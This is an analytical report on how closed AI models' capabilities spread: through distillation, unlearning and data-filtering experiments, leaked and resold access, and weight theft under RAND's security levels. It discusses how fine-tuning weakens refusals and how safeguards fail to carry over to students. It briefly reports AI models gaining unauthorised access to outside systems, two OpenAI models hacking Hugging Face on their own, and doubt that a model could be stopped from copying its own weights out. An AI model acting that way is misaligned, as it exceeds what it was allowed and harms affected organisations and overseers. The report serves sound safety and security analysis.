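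Even if the forecast comes true, the exclusivity window would lengthen by less than the doubling suggests. Going from a release every six months to one every year would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six. If each new model still came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's average lag would grow by the same three months. Other developers could also release models between Moonshot's. Three days before the Reuters report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

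## Experiments on whether a teacher's refusals keep hazardous knowledge from a student

Closed models refuse many dangerous requests, so a developer that distils one collects few dangerous answers. If these refusals also kept hazardous knowledge out of the student, distillation would spread dangerous capabilities more slowly than useful ones. Experiments support the idea that refusals keep this knowledge out only under conditions that real distillation rarely meets.

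### The argument from refusals

If a teacher model writes a student model's training text and refuses to write the dangerous parts, the student apparently cannot learn them. In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Goedecke applied a version of this argument to OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. He guessed, without inside knowledge, that OpenAI had trained them on heavily filtered or model-written text, partly because a model cannot pick up bad behaviour from text that contains none. He described keeping bad behaviour out of the model as the goal of such training, not a guaranteed result.

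The argument that a teacher's refusals keep hazardous knowledge from a student assumes that the student has no other source of that knowledge and that general skill in a field does not carry over into its hazardous parts. It also assumes that a teacher's answers convey only what they state, which is mostly but not entirely true.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained small teacher models on the questions of a graduate-level science test, then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated requests. The students' scores on the science test rose by 4.8 percentage points on average, and by 3.2 points when the teachers wrote only sequences of numbers. Some of the 3.2-point gain is probably noise, since one student gained 2.0 points from the numbers of a teacher that had never seen the questions. The same student gained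 3.5 points from the numbers of a teacher that had seen them, a difference of about three questions.

A teacher's preferences can similarly pass to students through unrelated data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that this happened even when the two models had started from different random weights, so a student from another company is not necessarily immune. But all these models were small, with at most about four billion weights, and neither study tested hazardous knowledge.

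Refusals pass to students much less easily. Mansurov and colleagues also taught teachers to refuse whenever a request contained a particular trigger, which they did at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary answers refused only about 1% of the time, roughly as often as before training. Students trained to match the teacher's full output probabilities on the same requests refused 57.5% of the time on average, but outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. The result fits Anthropic's claim that distilled models lack the original's safeguards, though real refusals may transfer differently because they respond to a request's meaning rather than an arbitrary trigger. A teacher's refusals might limit what a student knows, but the student can still be willing to share what it knows.

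### Students of teachers that had forgotten something

The best evidence for the argument comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model, but it usually only hides the capability, and a little more training brings it back. Lee and colleagues tested whether a student of such a model would inherit the hidden capability.

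Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They then trained a student, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model. The student learned English but not Korean, and when they later tried to teach it Korean, it learned about as slowly as a model that had only seen English. In a second experiment, students learned addition and subtraction from their teacher but not the multiplication and division it had unlearned.

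The result depended on how much of its skill at multiplication and division the teacher had lost. One unlearning method left the teacher solving 6.8% of problems, and another left it solving 1.3%. Students of the first teacher recovered the skill more easily.

Another experiment shows why this protection may not extend to commercial distillation. Lee and colleagues took a model that already knew both languages and trained it to imitate one that had never seen Korean, until their outputs were almost the same. The imitator still relearned Korean much faster than the other model learned it, so it had kept much of what it knew.

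Developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax are in a similar position. They distil into models already trained on a large amount of text, and imitating a teacher that refuses to discuss a subject does not erase what a student learned about it from that text.

A teacher that has unlearned a subject gives little useful information about any of it, while a refusing teacher answers most biology questions and declines those it recognises as dangerous. The students in these experiments also learned to match the teacher's full output probabilities, so the results may not hold for students trained on written answers.

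Lee and colleagues also tried a version of the method that needs less computation on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, using questions related to biological weapons and hacking. The student began as a partly damaged copy of the teacher instead of starting from random weights. It relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, but scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. The researchers suspect they trained it too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

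### What the student has already read

A developer could try to make the first premise true by removing hazardous text from the student's pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on all the text and others on text without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the main training set. A more selective filter, in which a small model checked the documents the list had flagged, used less than 1% as much computing as training.

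The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer to a biology question separately, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps by exploiting clues in the answers. Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed many of the questions that models could guess, but the test still measures knowledge of facts related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them.

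These results partly support the premise, because a model that has not read the hazardous text mostly lacks the knowledge. But distillation does not remove such text from a student's pretraining data. The student's developer has to do that, and may have little reason to. GLM-5.2 readily answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions, which is a weak warning sign.

Filtering must also be thorough. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. Roland and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that when developers have labelled only part of the hazardous data, filtering removes the capability far less completely than their method does. Their method confines each sensitive capability to a separate part of the model that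 the developer can leave out.

Even thorough filtering gives limited protection once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

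Getting that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection, which cost over $200,000 to make along with its tests. They expect that collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise, but they did not measure how much material an attacker would need.

The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without a model, so the model's help is worth less in that case. It could still matter to someone who does not understand the passage.

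### Whether general skill carries over

A student model that has never seen hazardous text may still learn enough about the surrounding subject to work out some of the hazardous knowledge. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one hazardous domain, training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

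Filtering experiments can also test for this carry-over, because they show what a model can do in a field it wasn't trained on. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They removed medical passages from the training text and kept other biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions.

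General biology was therefore little help to these models. But they were probably too small to reason from one subject to another, so the result may not apply to current models. Removing whole documents instead of individual passages was less effective, producing only a 30-fold handicap.

Maiwald and colleagues found more carry-over in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data from which they had removed all viral proteins. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and filtered models achieved 36% of that improvement (95% confidence interval 13 to 60%). On non-viral proteins, filtered models achieved 99% of the improvement.

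One family of viruses accounted for most of the damage from filtering, and performance on some others barely changed. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost no more than about $80 for the largest model.

In these experiments, larger models lost more from filtering and were harder to restore. They lost more because the unfiltered models they were compared with had learned more from the removed data. But the filtered models also improved on viral proteins with size. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models of the same size can therefore make filtering look increasingly successful while the filtered model's absolute ability rises, and absolute ability matters more for a fixed-capability target.

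According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data seems to work better when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it removes a niche topic. They consider it an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering. A teacher that refuses withholds a niche part of a subject and teaches the rest, which is closer to filtering out a niche topic, where results have been poor.

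Refusals probably protect least against hacking, because a model that learns to find and fix bugs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. If GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from general post-training, as Z.ai said, a student could gain a similar ability from coding answers that no teacher would have reason to refuse.

### OpenAI's estimate of what gpt-oss added

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied the related question of how dangerous the model could become if someone modified it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

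The modified model was less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either.

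gpt-oss added little biology capability beyond what other open-weight models already offered. The modified version did about as well as the best other open-weight models on two of the four tests, slightly better on a third and clearly better on the fourth. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the competing models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

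The study is therefore fairly reassuring about a single release, but less so about a series of them. Each new model might add only a little to what is already public, so a developer who assesses only that addition could approve every release, even if together they add a great deal.

One result in the study complicates the argument from refusals. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Half the data may have been enough, or the model may have learned what it needed from other subjects, and the comparison cannot show which. Halving the data is also a much weaker measure than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

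METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods from outside, but the experiments covered only two of OpenAI's three risk categories, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The comparison with o3 is also out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed-question biology tests. A newer open-weight model might be ahead of o3 but still well behind GPT-5.5, and the 2025 study does not estimate what releasing such a model would add.

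### What refusals still withhold, and the missing experiments

Refusals are most likely to matter for details that are absent from public text and hard to work out from general principles. If the teacher withholds them, the student's developer has to find another source, and a small group using the student may have none. Hiding the teacher's reasoning might also give some protection. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats distillation as a safety problem and combines model training and safeguards with efforts to detect and stop the people doing it, instead of relying on refusals alone.

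The experiments differ too much from current practice to show how much delay refusals add. The largest model in the filtering and unlearning studies had 6.9 billion weights, while GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion and went through far more post-training. Most of the tests also measured knowledge or prediction, not whether a model could help someone through a long practical task.

A more informative experiment would compare three copies of one strong open-weight model. Researchers would leave the first unchanged, train the second on answers from a current teacher that refuses dangerous requests, and train the third on answers from the same teacher with its refusals removed. The gap in hazardous knowledge between the second and third copies would show how much the refusals withheld, and the gap between the first and second would show how much the student learned despite them. Repeating the comparison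 with a base model whose pretraining data had been filtered would show whether distillation undoes the filtering. A developer or government institute would have to run the experiment securely and keep the models private, but it could publish the size of each gap.

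## Cases of access leaking through customers, partners and resellers

People can use a closed model's capabilities without copying it if they get unauthorized access to the original. Many people besides the developer's staff can send requests to the model, and some share or sell their access. How closed the model is depends on whom the developer gives access to and how well it can monitor them.

### Who can reach a closed model

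A developer usually sees and controls less when another company stands between it and the person using the model.

| Who has access | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customers | Requests and answers, unless it has agreed not to store them | Single requests or the whole account |
| Fine-tuning customers | The training examples and later requests | New training, or use of the modified model |
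| Customers of a cloud platform | Whatever its contract with the platform provides for | Sales through the platform; single users only with the platform's help |
| Firms hosting the model on their own premises | Only what the installation reports back | Updates; the running copy only if it needs a renewable licence |
| Vetted partners | Requests, but not always which employee sent them | The partner's access |
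| Contractors and outside testers | Requests, if the model runs on the developer's computers | The contractor's or tester's access |
| Customers of a reseller | Requests that seem to come from the reseller | The reseller's account, but not the person |

Even direct customers can be hard to monitor. Some businesses want zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets but leaves the developer with few records to search if it later suspects misuse. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system is meant to address this by combining zero data retention with automated monitoring, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*.

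Developers also have limited knowledge of their customers. In response to the June 2026 order on foreign nationals, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not verify nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

When a developer sells its models through cloud platforms, it may never deal directly with some of the customers. OpenAI also sells its models through Amazon's and Oracle's clouds, according to Tech Jack Solutions. A large company may prefer to buy this way because it has already approved the cloud provider as a supplier.

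Outside testers are few, but they often get the most dangerous version of a model. To measure how well a model can hack, they need a version without the safeguards that would make it refuse. For example, Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute a version of Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Four incidents that did not involve leaked access suggest that a developer could take months to notice a leak even when it has the evidence on file. During cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, Claude models were mistakenly connected to the internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but did not discover the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found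 nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Developers rely partly on written promises from contractors. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* requires subcontractors to keep a documented risk-management programme and assess their risks at least once a year. Such rules let OpenAI hold a careless subcontractor responsible, but a yearly assessment will not catch an employee who shares a login a week later.

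### Fine-tuning customers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Customers can use this fine-tuning to weaken the model's refusals.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On May 7, 2026, it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. They can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

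This will remove one way of weakening safeguards, but OpenAI did not present it as a safety measure. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI told developers that newer models need less fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may also remain available elsewhere. In February 2026 Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers on its own cloud (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). This adds little danger, because the models date from 2024 and anyone can now download and retrain stronger ones, but the same arrangement for a current frontier model would matter much more.

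### The Mythos Preview case

The best-known leak of access to a restricted model involved Claude Mythos Preview and reportedly began on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic also introduced Project Glasswing that day, a programme that let selected organisations use the model for defence. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, received access along with about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

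Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since April 7. The forum's members collect information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in partly through that person's access. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

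Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). It added that it had no indication the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. In that statement, Anthropic did not name the vendor or confirm that the group had used the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026).

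The group said it had not used the model for hacking. Its members described themselves as curious, but they also reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not detect them. If so, monitoring limited what they did even though access restrictions had failed. People planning a serious attack might have accepted the risk of detection, since they would need the model only briefly.

Security specialists disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had failed at its weakest link. The Next Web called the leak as much a failure of the vendor's security as of Anthropic's control over the model. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already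 have gained access. The leak to hobbyists isn't evidence of that, although a state certainly has better means than a hobbyist forum.

Leaked access can end exclusivity early for a small group without making the capability generally available. A few people got leaked access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, so by definition the exclusivity window closed for them that day. It stayed open for months for almost everyone else, since the best open-weight model still trailed Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index in October.

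### The number of partners

Lindner's argument that more partners make a leak more likely is easy to put into numbers. If each of *n* partners has the same independent chance *p* of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 40 partners and a 1% chance at each, this comes to 33%. At 5% each, it is 87%.

| Partners | 1% yearly chance at each | 5% yearly chance at each |
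|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

The last row is close to the size of Anthropic's programme after the company invited about 150 more organisations. The percentages in the column headings are invented, because nobody knows how often partners leak access. Most leaks probably never become public, and this one did only because the people involved showed it to a reporter.

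Keeping a partner's chance of a leak to 1% a year is already hard for a large company to achieve. If 50 people at each partner can use the model, only about one person in 5,000 would have to leak access each year to reach that rate. To keep the total risk from 40 partners below 10% a year, each partner would have to leak less than once in 380 years on average.

However, a restriction does not have to hold for a full year if an open-weight model will match the capability sooner. Over six months, the chance that at least one of 40 partners leaks access is 18% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one.

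Partners' risks of leaking access may also not be independent. Suppose the only risk comes from a single contractor that all 40 partners use, and that it has a 1% chance of leaking access in a year. The total risk is then 1%, compared with 33% if each partner had an independent 1% risk, but one leak could expose every partner's access. Estimates should also count contractors separately from partners. The person reportedly involved in the Mythos Preview case worked for a firm that evaluated Anthropic's models, so a count of the organisations in Project Glasswing could have missed the source of the leak.

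The formula treats all leaks alike, although an employee who shows the model to a friend does far less damage than one who sells access to criminals. A developer deciding whether to add a partner has to weigh the risk of a leak against the vulnerabilities the partner could find and fix.

### Resold accounts

Access to publicly sold models leaks on a much larger scale. Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow people in China to use their models, but resellers there offer access openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants make a living by reselling access. They advertise on sites such as GitHub and Taobao and take payment in yuan.

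*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports that buyers include students, professors, software developers and companies, and that some pay a tenth of the official price. Most seem to want ordinary help with coding or research.

Estimates of the market's size are rough. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the security company Okta, reports nearly 900 active users on one service. A much larger service, b.ai, passed two million users within six months of its founding, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI"招安"孙宇晨* (2026). Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has received up to $2.3 billion from buyers of unofficial access. If that is even roughly right, Anthropic has a financial reason to tolerate some of this trade, although it has kept tightening its rules.

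When a request comes through a reseller, the developer sees the reseller's account and network address instead of the customer's. The developer can still block a dangerous request, and refusal training still applies because the request reaches the same model. But it can't easily identify the customer or keep them out. Qian reports that after a ban, suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Resellers also hold a copy of every exchange, which they could sell to developers for distillation.

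Resale undermines regional bans and account bans more than it undermines withholding a capability. The services Feldman and Qian describe sell models that are already public in other countries, and those models still refuse the same requests. Qian warns that a terrorist could hide behind the same kind of intermediary, which would make an investigation harder even if the model refused most of the terrorist's requests.

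People who buy access through resellers can't be sure which model they are getting. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the official version. Resellers can cut costs by secretly substituting a cheaper model, so some of their customers don't get the capability they paid for.

Both developers tightened their rules in November 2026. The OpenAI services agreement already prohibited customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the codes that identify an account. Since November 20, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models have also needed its approval, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). Apps that only use a model for their own features do not need approval. Approved services must maintain safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected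 misuse and coordinate enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Huxiu interprets this to mean that a user banned by one service should not be able to move to another.

The rule will probably most affect resellers that want to operate legally. Huxiu expects b.ai, which accepts anonymous payments, to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. Resellers that already ignored the ban on selling keys have little reason to apply for approval. The rule is too new to have shown results.

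Anthropic's approach depends more on who the customer is. Since April 2026 it has required some users to submit government identification and a live photograph. Its updated policy, which took effect on November 12, excludes organisations based in unsupported regions and those controlled or mostly owned by people or organisations there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

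### Leaked use and leaked weights

A developer can end leaked use of a model that runs on its own computers. It can close an account, cut off a contractor or, in the extreme case, switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did on the day of the June order. The next day, as Lawfare notes, Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights, which no order could have recalled.

A developer can revoke access only after noticing the leak, and doing so does not undo what people have already done. Someone who used Mythos Preview for two weeks could keep any vulnerabilities the model had found and any code it had written to exploit them. But they could not ask it for more after losing access, so they would need another model as their information went out of date.

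Hosting a model on a customer's premises is riskier than other kinds of authorised access because the customer's computers hold the weights, perhaps in encrypted form. An intruder might extract a usable copy, which the developer could not revoke.

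## Assessments of whether model weights can be kept secret

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately escapes the developer's restrictions on access and avoids the cost of training. That cost was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. The thief still needs computers to run the model and has to know its design, which the weights themselves may reveal.

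Someone who steals a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards, just as someone who downloads published weights does. The public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

A model can be stolen even if nobody outside the company can query it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an Anthropic model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that the company intends to use only internally. Rivals cannot distil a model they have no access to, so they would have to steal it or build their own.

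### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then described the security that would probably stop each class. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), used the same classes.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation | What the defence requires |
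|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Modern platforms and standard security products |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good industry practice, applied everywhere |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access, and two independent layers of security |
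| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Key protections built into hardware, and four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on an isolated network, and eight independent layers |

The third class includes insiders because stopping them costs about as much as stopping a criminal group. Insiders have much less money but may already have access to the weights. Level 3 therefore depends on giving fewer people access and having them work through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

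In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not think standard products and practices could protect any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, which is a serious problem for companies that make their money by selling online access to models.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

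RAND counted 38 methods of attack, in categories that include software flaws, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion and recruitment of staff. A strong defence against one category does not make up for a weak defence against another. A company can guard its main data centre well and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten copy elsewhere.

The large size of model weights helps defenders. If a model takes up one terabyte and the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold it to one megabyte per second, copying the weights out takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, but others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

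There was much more agreement about confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it without the key. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology promising but not ready. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attempt by a company called OPAQUE to apply the idea to weights. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so it did not test whether the method would keep weights secure.

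AI is enabling small groups of attackers to do more. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reports that the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals has collapsed. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face using at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). RAND's classes are based on the assumption that such skill takes people and money. If it no longer does, a company with level 2 security may face individuals who can do what once took a criminal group, although the company can use the same models to look for flaws in its own systems.

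### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic, a leading developer, is still short of the top of RAND's scale, judging by its public plans. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called ASL-3, which are meant partly to prevent the theft of weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In its current safety roadmap, Anthropic hopes that these measures will keep models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but adds that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

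In the same month that it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only state-compromised insiders who were highly sophisticated. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, so on paper ASL-3 covers only part of RAND's level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. On its own, Anthropic commits only to protecting its models at least as strongly as ASL-3 requires and to researching stronger protections. It argues that if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others continued, the least careful developers would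 set the pace of development.

This gap is more worrying because Anthropic thinks its systems could automate large teams' research as soon as early 2027, but its target date for broadly strengthening internal security is July 2027. Even level 4 might be too low by then. One reader, commenting on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argued that a model that could do this research would be so valuable that a state might make stealing it a top priority, and level 4 is not designed to stop top-priority operations.

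Progress towards level 5 has been mixed. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a study of extreme security practices to work on more immediate improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and planned to run models in some of them soon, but it had not focused on the physical security these environments would need.

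Outside critics have found gaps in Anthropic's account of its defences. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's own report, notes that after-the-fact monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computing clusters. Mowshowitz was unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying its own weights to outside computers. These critics relied mainly on what Anthropic chose to publish, which is much weaker evidence than a hostile test of its systems would be.

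### The public record of leaks

The best-known leaks of model weights are several years old. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND considers that at least one of the leaked models, and perhaps both, was a leading model at the time.

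In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders. The leaks suggest that hosting models on customers' premises is risky, but they are little evidence of how well a company can guard weights that stay on its own computers.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025, and the prominent cases of 2026 did not involve stolen weights either. In one, people gained access to Mythos Preview but did not obtain a copy of the model. In September, US agencies warned about developers copying models through their outputs, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

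### Why thefts might stay hidden

A state that stole weights would want to keep the theft secret, because a victim who discovered it would fix the weakness the state had used. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. State hackers often go undetected in a network for years.

The developer may not notice a theft either. Anthropic overlooked its models' unintended internet access during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons were off for about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, and that the setting responsible also turned off logging. Neither case involved stolen weights, but serious lapses can last for months at a leading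 developer.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework that would count the theft of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A duty to report such incidents would make it harder for companies to hide thefts but could not reveal thefts that the companies had missed.

A short calculation shows how little the silence proves. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that a state has stolen a certain model. Let *d* be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft falls to

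*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 50% and *d* is 10%, the result is 47%, so the silence barely lowers the estimate. If *d* were 80%, the result would be 17%. When someone posts the weights of a leading model online, *d* is close to 100%, because people quickly find and share them. The public record is therefore good evidence about such leaks but poor evidence about espionage.

Rivals' behaviour provides a little more evidence that Claude's weights have not been stolen. Chinese developers spent much of 2026 collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, which they would have had little reason to do if they already had the weights of the same models. But a state could have stolen the weights without sharing them with companies, partly to keep the theft secret.

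### Stolen weights that stay secret

When someone publishes stolen weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and RAND sees no further value in guarding the remaining copies. If a state steals the weights and keeps them to itself, only that state gains access. A restriction meant to keep the capability from that state has then failed, but it may still work against terrorists and criminals.

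States that steal model weights have good reasons not to publish them, since publication would expose the theft and give the model to their rivals. They probably could not profit from selling access either. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and economies of scale. He allows a possible exception if the stolen model was not already on sale and offered unusually good performance for its price.

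The capability could still spread further. A government might pass the weights to domestic companies, which could use them to train and publish their own models. It might also lose the weights to another thief. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

A stolen model loses some of its value as better ones appear, but it keeps whatever capabilities it had. The loss of value therefore helps only if the aim is to keep others from having a frontier model.

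### Stealing the know-how

A rival can steal the knowledge of how to train a model instead of stealing a finished one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "algorithmic insights". It includes model designs, ways of selecting data, post-training methods and techniques for running models efficiently.

Knowledge of training methods is harder to guard than weights because it exists in many places at once. A method may be in code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Limits on outgoing traffic offer little protection when the secret fits in a few sentences, and a secret that short can still be valuable. Someone could have revealed the attention mechanism behind the transformer, one of the field's most important ideas, in an overheard phone call.

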